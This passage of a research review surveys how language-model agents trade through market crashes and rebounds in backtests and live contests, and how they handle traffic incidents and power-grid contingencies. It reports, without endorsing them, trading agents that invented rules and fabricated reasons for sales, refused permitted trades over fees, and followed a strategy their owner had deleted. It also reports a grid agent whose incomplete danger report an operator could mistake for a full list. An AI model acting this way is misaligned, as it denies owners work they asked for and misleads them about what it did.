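All six models beat the index in 2022 because they held less stock. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the best result that year after placing only four orders. The same caution cost the agents money in 2026. The trend-following rule's 67.4% return in 2020 is partly inflated because the stock list consists of companies that are large today. Holding all 56 in equal amounts would have returned 40.1% that year.

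During the pandemic crash, the agents sold most of their stocks and were slow to buy back in. On average, they held 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak on 19 February 2020 and 14% at its low on 23 March. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they were back to only 42%.

In a simplified example, an agent starts with $100, and the market falls by a third and then regains all of it. If the share of the agent's money in stocks moves evenly from 69% to 14% during the fall and from 14% to 42% during the recovery, it has about $85 at the low and $95 at the end. If it had put $69 in stocks at the start and never traded, it would have had $77 at the low and $100 at the end. Selling during the fall reduces the agent's largest loss, but buying back late keeps it from recovering all of that loss.

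Whether selling was a mistake therefore depends on how large a loss the owner could accept. Between the peak and the low, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash lost an average of 16.6%, about half as much as the index. An owner who could not accept a loss of more than 20% would have been glad that the models sold.

The agents seem to have reacted to prices more than to news. When Wang removed the headlines, the same two models lost 15.9% in the crash, which was not measurably different from their loss with headlines. After bad headlines about stocks they held, the models sold 31.4% of those stocks when they could see the headlines and 31.2% when they could not.

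Reacting late cost agents more when they could bet on falling prices. In a separate test of three models, allowing these bets raised returns by 9.0 percentage points in the slow decline of 2022 but lowered them by 14.4 points in 2020. The models placed their 2020 bets after the crash, and over the next five days the stocks they had bet against beat the index by an average of 2.2%. In another version, the models could borrow money to build positions worth up to twice their own funds, but none of them did, whereas a reckless trader would probably have borrowed at least some.

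Returns from a single run are weak evidence of skill. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average, while 8.7 points separated the best and worst models of 2026. None of the 91 runs earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to broad types of stock would explain.

### A cash rule in the prompt

One sentence in the prompt can greatly change an agent's exposure. Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash whenever the benchmark labeled the market "uncertain" or "risk-off". The model traded nine stocks and index funds, with two runs in each of the three periods. Its average exposure was 30.3 percentage points lower than in matching runs without the rule, and its maximum drawdown was 9.4 points smaller. Exposure was lower in all six pairs.

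The model seems to have gone further than the rule required. A 30% cash minimum can force an agent to cut its invested share by at most 30 points, and by that much only if it would otherwise have been fully invested. This minimum applied only in some market conditions, so its effect should have been smaller. The prompt may have made the model more cautious in general.

The effect on returns averaged −5.6 points, but the 95% interval, from −19.4 to +4.5, was too wide to show whether returns rose or fell. Results with a fixed minimum of 50% cash help explain this uncertainty. That rule raised returns by 24.3 points in 2022 and lowered them by 24.8 points in 2020, leaving almost no difference over the three periods. It also cut the average maximum drawdown by 18.4 points. A cash rule reliably limits losses, but its effect on returns depends on what the market does next.

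### Why the two replays disagree

In both backtests, agents were too cautious in rising markets. In falling markets, Li and colleagues describe agents that took too much risk, while Wang describes agents that held little stock and bought back late. The studies differ in almost every way that could affect these results.

| | Li and colleagues | Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o-mini | Six models, most of them newer |
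| Falling markets | 2008 | Early 2020, and 2022 |
| What the agent manages | One stock | Up to ten stocks, plus cash |
| Description of market conditions in the prompt | None listed among the inputs | A label such as "risk-off" |
| Trading style in the instructions | "Aggressive trader" for FinAgent | None |
| Main evidence about risk | Sharpe ratios | Share of money in stocks |

The results cover different years, so they do not strictly contradict each other. Under FINSABER's 20% rule, 2020 and 2022 both count as sideways years rather than bear years, because the index fund gained 17.2% in 2020 and lost 18.6% in 2022. An agent might handle the slow decline of 2022 well and still fail in a banking crisis like the one in 2008.

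Older models are a plausible cause, but the evidence is weak. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model whose training data ends in December 2023, lost only 1.6% in 2022. But it kept its losses small by hardly trading, so it showed no skill in recognising a bad market. Nobody has run the same models through both benchmarks.

The number of stocks may matter more, because it changes the effect of doing nothing, which could look reckless in FINSABER and timid in rta-bench-1. FINSABER's return formula treats an agent as either fully in its one stock or fully out, so an agent that buys once and then does nothing stays fully exposed through a crash. In rta-bench-1, the agent starts with $100,000 in cash and has to order each stock separately, so one that buys a single small position and then does nothing remains mostly in cash.

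The market label could also explain much of the difference. A regime shift is hard to handle in large part because it is hard to notice, and a prompt that calls the market "risk-off" helps the agent notice it. Wang did not run the agents without the label, so its effect is unknown. An agent without such a signal may not cut its exposure as quickly.

Wang's evidence on how much risk agents take is stronger because it includes daily exposure and covers several models. The evidence for recklessness comes mainly from an older model in one crisis, and the Sharpe ratio cannot separate high exposure from bad timing. A useful test would run one model through 2008 with a single stock and then with a portfolio, each with and without the label, and record its exposure.

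### Models that remember the test

Every model in these two backtests was trained on text about the crashes it traded through. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual moves was 0.69 for 2022 and 0.25 for periods after its training cutoff. For 2022, the correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B.

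An agent that used this memory well would buy more stock in 2020 and less in 2022, but GPT-5.6 Luna held more in both years when it could see real names and dates. Its average return rose from 0.9% to 14.4% in 2020 and fell from −3.7% to −9.7% in 2022. Across all models, 38 of 43 runs with names had more exposure to market movements than matching runs without them.

Li and colleagues accept that GPT-4o-mini may have seen some of the test period in training, but say that any leak would favour the agents and so cannot explain their poor results. Wang's results complicate this argument, because familiar names made those agents hold more stock even in a falling year. A model might keep a company's shares through a crash because it knows the company later became a great success, so remembering could increase its losses.

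Memory makes some forecasts look better than they are. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) found that a model's forecasts of companies' investment spending were more informative about events it was more likely to remember. An increase of one standard deviation in the paper's measure of recall strengthened the link between the forecasts and the real outcome by about 12%. The pattern disappeared for periods after the model's training cutoff, as it should if memory was the cause.

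Restricting an agent to old documents doesn't remove what the model learned in training. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) makes this point about FINSABER, which controls the data an agent receives but not what the model has memorised. EnterpriseArena and rta-bench-1 hide names and dates, which helps, but a model may still recognise a market that falls by a third in five weeks.

### Tomorrow's news in today's prompt

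A backtest can also leak future information through the timing of its news. Companies often publish results after the stock market closes at 4 p.m. If a backtest matches news to prices by date alone, an agent can trade on a 4:05 p.m. headline at that day's closing price, before the market has reacted.

Wang measured the effect with a simple rule that buys a stock for one day after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade in 2026. When it could act only after publication, at the next market opening, it lost 0.067% per trade. The false profit came from 178 headlines published after the close, which appeared to earn 1.03% each.

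Leaked information does not always improve an agent's results. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash the evening's headlines early but made them trade at the next morning's prices. Their returns did not measurably change, and their maximum drawdowns grew by 2.0 points. Prices already reflected the news by the time the models could trade.

To find such leaks, rta-bench-1 replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones and checks that nothing the agent saw up to that day changes. The benchmark's original settings missed every one-day leak that Wang planted in the 2026 runs, because the agents made no decisions on the chosen days. After Wang moved the checks to decision days, they caught all 48 planted leaks across the three periods.

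Published research on trading agents rarely rules out these problems. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies. The date when information became available was relevant in 14 of them, and none of those fully documented it. Eleven of 16 did not address what the model might have memorized. Of ten studies with real market prices and complete dates, eight had no continuous test of a year or longer. The sample was not random, so these shares may not hold for the whole field.

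### A fall after the training cutoff

The simplest way to keep a model from relying on its memory of past markets is to test it on months after its training data ends. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *STOCKBENCH*, had 13 models trade 20 large American stocks from 3 March to 30 June 2025, a period that included a sharp fall and a recovery. Holding all 20 stocks in equal amounts returned 0.4%, with a drawdown of 15.2%. Eight of the models earned more, and all 13 had smaller drawdowns, between 11.2% and 14.9%.

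This fits Wang's finding that agents lose less than the market when it falls. But when Chen and colleagues looked at January to April 2025 separately, they found that every agent did worse than simply holding the stocks. From May to August, every agent did better. The agents may have done worse in the first period because they sold during the fall and missed the start of the rebound, but this is a guess, since the study does not report how much they had invested in stocks. The test also leaves out trading costs, which would lower the returns of agents that trade often.

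Testing a model on the four months after its training cutoff uses data it could not have seen in training, but the period is short. Any such test of a new model is limited to the market conditions since its training ended, which may not include a crash. Replaying 2008 tests the model on a real crisis, but one it has read about. A simulator can create a new crisis, though it is uncertain how realistic that crisis would be.

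### When agents' own sales move prices

A replay also assumes that an agent's trades would not have changed prices. This is reasonable for one account of $100,000, but not for many large accounts selling at the same time. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested this in a simulated market that was already falling for outside reasons. The market fell 9.2% without agents and 12.9% with 400 agents running on a DeepSeek model. Agents deepened the crash by at least 3.5 percentage points in all 15 variations of the setup, but they amplified small shocks only in markets with few other traders.

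*CrashGym* (2026), another simulator, includes a mechanism that can produce such a spiral. After a burst of selling, the dealer that normally buys cuts its offers to buy to as little as a quarter of their usual size. The next sale then pushes the price down further, which makes the dealer cut its offers more.

In rta-bench-1, an agent cautiously cut its exposure from 69% to 14% in the replay of 2020, and it could sell at the historical prices. If agents managing a large part of the market had made the same decision in the same weeks, they would have sold at lower prices and increased everyone else's losses.

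## Records of agents trading live markets

In live trading, a language model cannot rely on remembered prices, because its training data does not include future ones. Since 2025, several groups have let language models trade in live markets, some with simulated accounts and some with real money. Most of these runs lasted between two weeks and three months, and few included an abrupt change in the market.

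### What overconfidence would look like in a trading log

A trading log lists what an agent bought and sold, and sometimes its reasons, but it rarely includes a probability. Researchers therefore have to infer overconfidence from the trades, and each possible sign of it can have another cause.

| Sign | What to look for | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Position size | Stakes that stay the same or grow as outcomes become less certain | The owner chose the size |
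| Concentration | Most of the money in a few assets that tend to fall together | The program offers only a few assets |
| Adding to losers | Buying more as the price falls, without new evidence | A rule that restores a target share after each price move |
| Missing exits | A losing position with no planned selling point, or a plan the agent ignores | A failed order, or an agent that stopped checking |

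Position size is the easiest of these to test. For an asset with volatility σ whose expected return exceeds the interest rate by μ, the Kelly rule stakes about μ/σ² of the agent's capital. If one asset is twice as volatile as another and the agent stakes the same amount on both, it is acting as if μ were four times as large for the more volatile asset. Without strong evidence for that, the agent should stake less on the more volatile asset.

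### Real money in DX Terminal Pro

In an event called DX Terminal Pro, which ran from 26 February to 18 March 2026, users put real money into 3,505 agents that traded 12 newly created memecoins, cryptocurrencies whose prices depend mostly on attention. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*. They work for DX Research Group, the company that built and ran the event.

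Every agent used Qwen3-235B and had to choose about every five minutes whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees. Owners set five sliders, including one for trading activity and one for trade size, and could add a strategy in ordinary language, but they could not place trades themselves.

The company revised the prompt 24 times before launch. The next table shows the main faults it found in testing.

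| What agents did | Change to the prompt | Result in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sold because of rules they had invented | Told agents that past decisions set no precedent, and banned invented rules | Fell from 57% to 3% of sales |
| Refused to trade because of the fee | Put the fee beside typical daily price moves of 10% to 50% | Fell from 32.5% to under 10% of decisions not to trade |
| Sold a crashing coin whose holders would receive compensation | Explained the compensation before the crash | Share of money invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0% |
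| Traded less at the highest activity setting than at the middle one | Removed numerical targets | Activity rose with the setting again |
| Treated the time since the last trade as a signal | Banned fixed schedules and filtered repeated notes | Became less common |

Some of these faults made the agents too timid. When the company moved the sentence about fees from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, the share of reasoning that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. An agent's apparent caution may therefore just result from fees appearing early in its prompt.

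The software around the model also imposed hard limits. It rejected trades that exceeded the owner's maximum size, involved coins outside an approved list, or would fill at too poor a price. The cap on purchases of a new coin started low and rose over the coin's first 50 minutes. The model could not withdraw money or change its own settings.

The company kept the prompt and the hard limits fixed for all 21 days. The improvements in the table therefore come from changes to wording before launch, and nobody measured the effect of tighter or looser hard limits. The owners' settings did vary, with large effects. Agents traded in 2.8% of their decisions at the lowest activity setting and 16.8% at the highest. At the highest trade-size setting, they spent about 95% of their available money on a single purchase, which would look reckless in a log even though it followed the owner's setting.

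*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) re-examined these records and found that fabrication had continued. It appeared in 13.3% of trades early in the run and 6.1% three weeks later. Among decisions not to trade, the rate stayed between 41% and 54%.

16.2% of the accounts ended in profit, and the median account kept about 49% of its value. Fees could account for much of the loss. An agent that repeatedly put all its money into a coin and sold it at the same price would lose half its money to fees after 15 purchases and 15 sales. The average agent made nearly 90 trades, though many used only part of its money.

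The agents also tended to make the same trades at the same time. On 1 March, 1,544 of them, or 45% of those active, bought a coin called FEET within an hour. They could not communicate, but they ran on the same model and saw the same prices, and each purchase made the coin look more popular to the next agent. In the largest wave of selling, agents sold another coin 438 times, with a median of 9.5 seconds between sales.

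The company counted 3,878 such waves, but it used a low threshold of ten agents selling the same coin within ten minutes. If half of the roughly 300,000 trades over 21 days were sales, spread evenly across 12 coins, each coin would have been sold about four times every ten minutes. Many of the waves may therefore have been ordinary busy periods.

Groups of more than 1,500 agents already exist. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, 1,500 would be about 1% of the agent-run accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026.

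### A second fleet compared with retail traders

The company's next system, DXAP, let users create agents that trade perpetual futures on the Hyperliquid exchange. These contracts follow the price of an asset and allow leverage, so a trader can hold a position worth several times the money behind it. Most DXAP accounts started with $10,000 of simulated money and traded at live prices. By July 2026, nearly all the active agents used the model qwen3.7-plus.

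Barton and colleagues compared these agents with ordinary traders on Hyperliquid over periods ending on 15 August 2026. A round trip means opening a position and closing it.

| Measure | Period | DXAP agents | Retail traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round trips that made money | Four days | 41% of 353 | 50% of 16,009 |
| Median return per round trip | Four days | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Entries that bet on a rise | Four days | About 78% | About 60% |
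| Accounts in profit | One week | 15% of 117 | 53% of 4,828 |

The gap in winning trades is less certain than these counts suggest. If the 353 round trips were independent, the agents' 41% would have a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, and a gap of nine points would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But positions opened on the same day depend on the same price moves, and Barton and colleagues found that ignoring this makes error ranges about 2.5 times too narrow. Correcting for it raises the standard error to about 6.5 points, so chance could easily produce the gap. The agents also bet on rises more often than retail traders did, so they would have done worse in any week when prices fell.

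The retail traders come from the exchange's leaderboard, which may favour successful traders. The study describes a sample of 1,961 traders but does not explain how it arrived at 4,828 accounts. The simulated accounts, meanwhile, had lower trading costs than real ones would, which improved the agents' results.

Owners shaped what the agents did, so even a reliable gap would not show that the model was a worse trader than people. When an owner's strategy specified a level of leverage, the agent's actual leverage followed it closely (rank correlation 0.84). Changing the model might have made little difference, since the company replayed 416 recorded decisions with three leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their choices.

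Owners can also push a cautious agent to take risks. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) describes a software engineer who had Claude trade $100,000 in a simulated account. The agent kept choosing large, stable companies, and he repeatedly overrode it to get riskier trades. Someone who read only the log might blame the agent for those risks.

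### Position sizes and exits in DXAP

The DXAP agents did not reduce their leverage when prices became more volatile. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how much the asset's price had moved in the previous 24 hours. Volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile group as in the calmest, but median leverage was 5 in every group. The median position size rose from $3,500 in the calmest group to $5,000 in the most volatile.

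If leverage stays the same, liquidation is more likely in a volatile market. The exchange liquidates a position (closes it by force) when losses have used up nearly all the money behind it. With a leverage of 5, that happens after a price move of about 20% against the position. A typical daily move was about 1.5% in the calmest group and 8.6% in the most volatile, so a 20% move would be 13 times the usual size in the calmest group but only 2.3 times in the most volatile. The liquidation rate was 0.7% in the calmest group and 4.3% in the most volatile.

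This matches the first sign of overconfidence, but the owners' settings explain much of it. Of the 205 liquidations, 128 came from agents that followed price trends and had the highest setting for trading frequency. These agents held about 11% of all positions, and roughly 18% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of the rest. None of the 411 positions held by trend-following agents with lower frequency settings ended in liquidation.

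In 45% of entries, the agents stated how far the price would have to move before liquidation, but they chose the same position sizes as in entries where they didn't. Of the positions with a stated distance, 5.8% were liquidated, compared with 1.2% of the others, perhaps because agents did the calculation mainly for aggressive trades. Asking an agent to state a risk is therefore a weak substitute for limiting its position.

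Many agents also failed to keep their gains. For 43.2% of positions, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within 24 hours of entry, but about half of these positions closed at a loss. The typical position lasted about two hours in the August comparison, so some of the favourable moves may have come after the agent had sold.

A fixed rule that sold at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position. About 60% of that improvement would have come from avoiding liquidations. The rule still would not have made the fleet of agents profitable.

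Some exits were missing because of a software error rather than the agents' beliefs. In one 48-hour period, the error left 24 of 35 new positions without the protective orders that should have closed them. When such orders were in place, the agents kept to the plan in all 131 exits that the company checked.

In a clear case of stale context, one agent also opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and it was still citing the strategy three weeks later. Barton and colleagues don't report how often agents added to losing positions, so the DXAP record doesn't show whether that sign of overconfidence was common.

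### The tariff shock of April 2025

DeepFund is a test in which agents manage simulated money at live prices. In *Time Travel is Cheating*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) used it to give nine models $100,000 each to invest in five American companies from 17 March to 17 April 2025. Share prices fell sharply in early April, when the American government announced heavy tariffs on imports, and rebounded on 9 April, when it paused most of them.

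| Account | Return | Largest drawdown | Return if it had kept its first-day portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | +1.1% | 5.5% | −3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −5.7% | 14.5% | −5.6% |
| S&P 500 index | −6.9% | 13.7% | Not applicable |

DeepSeek-V3 invested nearly 90% of its money at the start, mostly in the oil company Chevron and two financial firms. It had little cash left when prices fell, and its drawdown was the largest of the nine models. Grok 3 mini kept about 60% in cash. According to the DeepFund team's conference slides, *Going Live with DeepFund for Real-Time Fund Investment Benchmarking* (2025), Grok 3 mini bought during the fall and profited from the rebound. Neither model predicted the rebound, including the 15% rise in Apple's shares on 9 April.

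DeepSeek-V3's portfolio could be called concentrated, but that is weak evidence of overconfidence. The researchers offered only five stocks, and an ordinary index fund, which holds almost no cash, had a drawdown nearly as large. Trading in response to the news generally didn't help, since eight of the nine models would have ended with more if they had kept their first-day portfolios.

On 3 April, Chevron's price fell about 6%, and an agent that already held 184 shares bought 68 more. It said it did so because the program's risk module had calculated a higher target for its holding. This was the more cautious account, with about 60% of its money in cash. The other account had only 4% in cash and sold 27 shares to meet its own target. Without the cash balances and the targets, the purchase would look like adding to a losing position, and a reader could easily mistake which agent was taking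 more risk. The appendix attributes the purchase to DeepSeek-V3, but the cash balances fit the main text only if the two models' labels are swapped.

Other live tests include milder market changes. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) followed 21 models for 50 trading days. During a rise in technology shares in August 2025, the agents' average cash holdings fell from 17% to 7.5% of their portfolios within four trading days. All of them lost money when prices dropped on 10 October, and most then increased their cash holdings. Similarly, in replays of 2020, agents sold as prices fell.

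Gemini 2.5 Pro had increased its cash holdings before the October drop and lost the least that day, but its stock return over the whole test was the second lowest. The worst drawdown of any model's stock portfolio was only 3.5%, so the test shows little about how the models would handle a crisis.

*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent Market Arena, a live trading test the team ran in August and September 2025. All the agents misjudged a sudden rise in Bitcoin's price at the end of September. The test scores each buy or sell decision as a bet of the same size, so it can't show whether the agents were more confident than usual.

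The strongest contrary evidence comes from a market for items in the video game Counter-Strike 2, where prices crashed after a game update and recovered slowly. In *CSTrader* (2026), agents running on strong models made money while the market index fell 15.6%, and had much smaller drawdowns than the index. They had help from a system that combined prices, news and measures of how easily items could be sold.

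### Poor returns and unsafe decisions

Language models have lost real money in several public contests. The start-up Nof1 began its contest, Alpha Arena, by giving six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) notes that the models all received the same prompt and data, so differences between owners cannot explain their results.

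A later version had eight models trade American technology shares in four two-week contests. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reported that the models had lost about a third of their money overall and that only six of the 32 results were profitable. Given the same prompt, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and a Qwen model made 1,418. Nof1's founder said that models often choose the wrong position sizes and trade too much. But one contest involved high leverage, so some of the risk came from the rules.

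*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a test in which leading models gave probabilities about as accurate as the market's but still lost money betting. In another test, six models each had $10,000 to trade for 57 days on Kalshi, a market for bets on real events. They chose their own stakes, with no outside limit on risk, and each lost between 16% and 31%.

Whether the decisions behind these losses were unsafe depends on how much the owner could accept losing. The DXAP fleet lost about $217,000 between 8 June and 26 July 2026, after adjustment to a common fee. Its 500 agents started with $10,000 each, so this is about 4% of their money, which many owners could tolerate, though not a trader who needed it for next month's rent. DeepSeek-V3's account had recovered to about $102,900 by the end of June 2025, but it would already have broken a 10% drawdown limit in April if its owner had set one.

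An agent can also make an unsafe decision when the market has not changed. On 22 February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and instead sent everything it held, worth about $250,000 by its own account. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* reports that the agent had been running for less than three days. The error was in carrying out a payment, so better calibrated market forecasts would not have prevented it, but a limit on the size of each transfer could have.

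A reader can tell bad luck from an unsafe decision only if the log records the owner's loss limit and the settings in force at each trade.

### Why a live test seldom includes a crisis

If a market crashes once every ten years on average, a test of 24 trading days has about a 1% chance of including a crash, and a test of 50 days has about a 2% chance. A test would have to run for 30 years to have a 95% chance of including at least one. DeepFund happened to start about two weeks before the tariff announcement.

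Adding more agents doesn't solve this, because they all trade in the same market. If n agents' daily returns have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they provide about as much information about the average return as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With a correlation of only 0.1, 3,505 agents are equivalent to about ten. The FEET episode suggests that the real correlation could be much higher on the days that matter most.

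Each market day also happens only once, so nobody can rerun 3 April 2025 with DeepSeek-V3 holding more cash, or 1 March 2026 with a lower trade limit on DX Terminal Pro's agents. Researchers can run two versions of an agent side by side, but chance differences between them are large. When Barton and colleagues ran identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart, one lost $88 and the other made $21. They also withdrew two claims that a particular group of agents was profitable, after checking which days each group had traded.

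## Tests in traffic, power grids and weather

An agent that runs traffic lights or a power grid sees only what its sensors record at particular places, whereas everyone who trades a stock sees the same price. A fault in one place soon changes the readings in others, so the agent has to work out where the trouble started as well as whether conditions have changed.

### How a blocked lane misleads a controller

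For example, cars in a single lane arrive at a traffic light at 900 an hour and can cross at 1,800 an hour while the light is green. The light is green for 50 of every 90 seconds, so the lane can pass 1,800 × 50/90 = 1,000 cars an hour, slightly more than the 900 that arrive.

Then a van breaks down just beyond the light and halves the flow to 500 cars an hour, so the queue grows by 400 cars an hour. At 7 metres per vehicle, a 300-metre lane holds about 43 cars, so it fills in about 6.4 minutes. The queue then backs up into the previous junction and also stops drivers heading elsewhere.

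A sensor at the light counts the cars that pass. Its count falls from 900 an hour to 500, just as it would if 400 fewer drivers had set out. Suppose the controller gives the lane as much green time as that count would need on a clear road, plus five seconds:

green time = 90 × count/1,800 + 5.

This gives 50 seconds of green in normal traffic and 30 seconds once the count drops to 500. With 30 seconds, the blocked lane passes only 300 cars an hour and fills in about 4.3 minutes. The controller responds to the lower count by cutting the green time to 20 seconds, and then further towards 10. Each cut lowers the count again, which looks like more evidence that few people are driving.

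The controller has treated a change in the effect of its action (how many cars pass per second of green light) as a change in demand. A second sensor at the far end of the lane would reveal the mistake, because a low count with a full lane means a blockage. Even if the controller knew the cause, it might still have to hold traffic back at earlier junctions, because with the flow halved, a permanently green light would pass only 900 cars an hour.

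### A language model as traffic officer

When an accident blocks a junction, a police officer often takes over from the automatic lights. In *Virtual Traffic Police*, Wei, Wang and Yang (2026) gave part of this job to a language model. Conventional software still sets the lights, but the model reads the time, place and type of an incident and changes the controller's figures for how many cars can pass through each lane. In the example above, the model would replace 1,800 with 900.

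The researchers simulated an hour of morning traffic at one junction, using DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, both old models by December 2026. They also tested two conventional controllers. The "max-pressure" controller favours lanes with long queues, so it can give green time to a lane whose cars are blocked, which is the opposite of the mistake above. The predictive controller simulates the next few minutes and picks the timings with the best predicted result.

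For accidents and road works, the model could look up six past cases written by traffic engineers. After an accident in heavy traffic, the model cut the average delay under the max-pressure controller from 306 seconds to 232 with these cases and to 263 without them.

Gains were smaller during road works, and sometimes there were none. In moderate traffic, the average delay was 55 seconds with the predictive controller alone and 49 seconds with the model and the reference cases added. Adding GPT-4o without the cases raised the delay to 60 seconds. In one example with a completely blocked lane, the model without reference cases identified the problem but reacted too weakly, setting the lane's weight to 0.5 instead of zero.

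Small differences in these results may not mean much. The two models' delays often match to a hundredth of a second, which would happen if both chose the same settings and the simulator replayed the same hour of traffic. The ranking might have been different with another hour of traffic.

Wei and colleagues also tested two kinds of incident for which the model had no relevant reference cases: an ambulance that needed to get through, and an elderly pedestrian who walked too slowly to cross in the normal time. The table shows results in heavy traffic, with DeepSeek-V3 first and GPT-4o second in each pair.

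| Measure and controller | Controller alone | Model with a brief prompt | Full system, first encounter | Full system, second encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance delay, max-pressure | 98 s | 65 s / 72 s | 5 s / 71 s | 0 s / 6 s |
| Ambulance delay, predictive | 50 s | 66 s / 47 s | 4 s / 28 s | 2 s / 5 s |
| Elderly pedestrians who crossed in time, max-pressure | 30% | 4% / 16% | 84% / 98% | 99% / 99% |
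| Elderly pedestrians who crossed in time, predictive | 19% | 23% / 28% | 40% / 86% | 83% / 97% |

With only a brief prompt, the models made one controller much more dangerous for elderly pedestrians. The full system, which prompted the model to reason through set steps, did better than the controller alone even on its first encounter with an incident. It then used a second call to the language model to review the reasoning, and stored the result for the next encounter. That encounter was with the same incident, so the improvement shows that the system could use a correction but not that it could handle another new incident.

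The reviewing model also judged the decision without seeing the delays that followed. If it approved a bad decision, the system could later retrieve that decision as a good example.

The model's biggest advantage was that it received a description of what had happened, which Wei and colleagues assume cameras or drivers will supply. The controller in the blocked-lane example had to infer the cause from a falling count, and a description removes that difficulty. The "risk-off" label in Wang's market replay gave trading agents similar help.

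### Signal controllers without that description

Controllers that have to rely on traffic readings can do much worse. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) tested four methods of training signal controllers by reinforcement learning. They ran the controllers, none of which used a language model, on five simulated road networks, with two random incidents per hour in the disrupted runs.

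One method trained a separate controller for each junction. On a grid of 16 junctions in normal traffic, trips averaged about 145 seconds both with these controllers and with a simple rule that gives green to the direction with the most approaching cars. When training included incidents, the learned controllers' best average was 192 seconds, compared with 161 for the simple rule.

A sudden change was even harder for these controllers. When the researchers trained them in normal traffic and then introduced incidents, the average trip time rose from about 150 seconds to nearly 400. Continued training brought it down, but performance stayed erratic. Two other methods had smaller increases, of about 60 and 25 seconds, but got worse as training continued.

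The simple rule did worse than both the separately trained controllers and fixed timings on one network of 21 junctions, modelled on the German city of Ingolstadt. With incidents, it averaged 334 seconds, compared with 263 for the separately trained controllers and 309 for fixed timings.

In many of the tests, controllers trained only on normal traffic handled incidents better than those trained on incidents. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the controllers trained on incidents learned the details of particular ones, which varied in place, time and severity, and could not apply what they had learned to new incidents. In the key-and-hammer puzzles, by contrast, agents that saw enough successful switches usually learned a general habit of switching. This may be because the same remedy worked in every puzzle, while each traffic incident calls for a different one.

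Wei and colleagues' model had a description of the incident and Nguyen and colleagues' controllers did not, so these results don't show that language models are better traffic controllers. A fair comparison would give both the same information.

### Finding weak points in a power grid

Contingency analysis means calculating whether a power grid would stay within safe limits if one or more lines or generators failed. Language models can do well at such work when conventional software does the calculations. In *GridMind*, Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) connected several models to programs for planning and checking a grid. Every model had a 100% success rate in planning which generators should run on a standard 118-node test grid.

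Choosing what to calculate is harder. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, June 2026) asked agents to find the most dangerous double failures in a 39-node grid. The grid has 46 lines and other connections that can fail, which makes 1,035 possible pairs. An agent could test only 80 pairs and had to report the 20 it considered worst.

| Search method | Share of the 20 worst pairs reported | Severity of the worst pair found, relative to the true worst |
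|---|---|---|
| Test the pairs that carry the most power | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 96% |
| Random choice | 8% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% | 90% |
| Command-R-35B | 2% | 96% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1% | 83% |

GPT-5.5 had a tool that ranked pairs by the power they carried. It could have matched the top method by testing the first 80 pairs on that list, which would have found 52% of the worst pairs. GPT-5.5 searched differently, and its results also varied much more across the eight versions of the grid, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points compared with two for the simple method.

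The agents failed in different ways. Mistral-Nemo stopped after testing an average of 28 pairs, out of the 80 it was allowed. Command-R found 13% of the worst pairs but submitted a report in only one of its eight runs. GPT-5.5 used all 80 tests and reported only pairs it had tested, so it made no unsupported claims about danger. However, an operator who took its report as a complete list would have missed most of the worst pairs.

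None of the language models tried to make the grid safer. A simple script that shifted power generation reduced the average severity of the 20 worst pairs by 8%. But this step is optional in the benchmark, so skipping it is weak evidence that the models are passive.

The danger score leaves out voltage problems, which real operators have to check, so GPT-5.5's result measures how well it searches a simplified grid.

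### Models with and without a solver

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, a July 2026 tutorial by Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, compared models working alone with models that could call a solver. A solver is a program that calculates the answer to a mathematical problem, such as how power flows through a grid. In one test, the models scheduled electric-car charging on 20 real days at a site with a 50-kilowatt limit.

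| Who made the schedule | Energy not delivered | Cars fully served | Average daily peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 28 kWh | 71% | 47 kW |
| GPT-4o alone | 209 kWh | 36% | 77 kW |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 265 kWh | 28% | 28 kW |
| Either model with the solver | 28 kWh | 71% | 47 kW |

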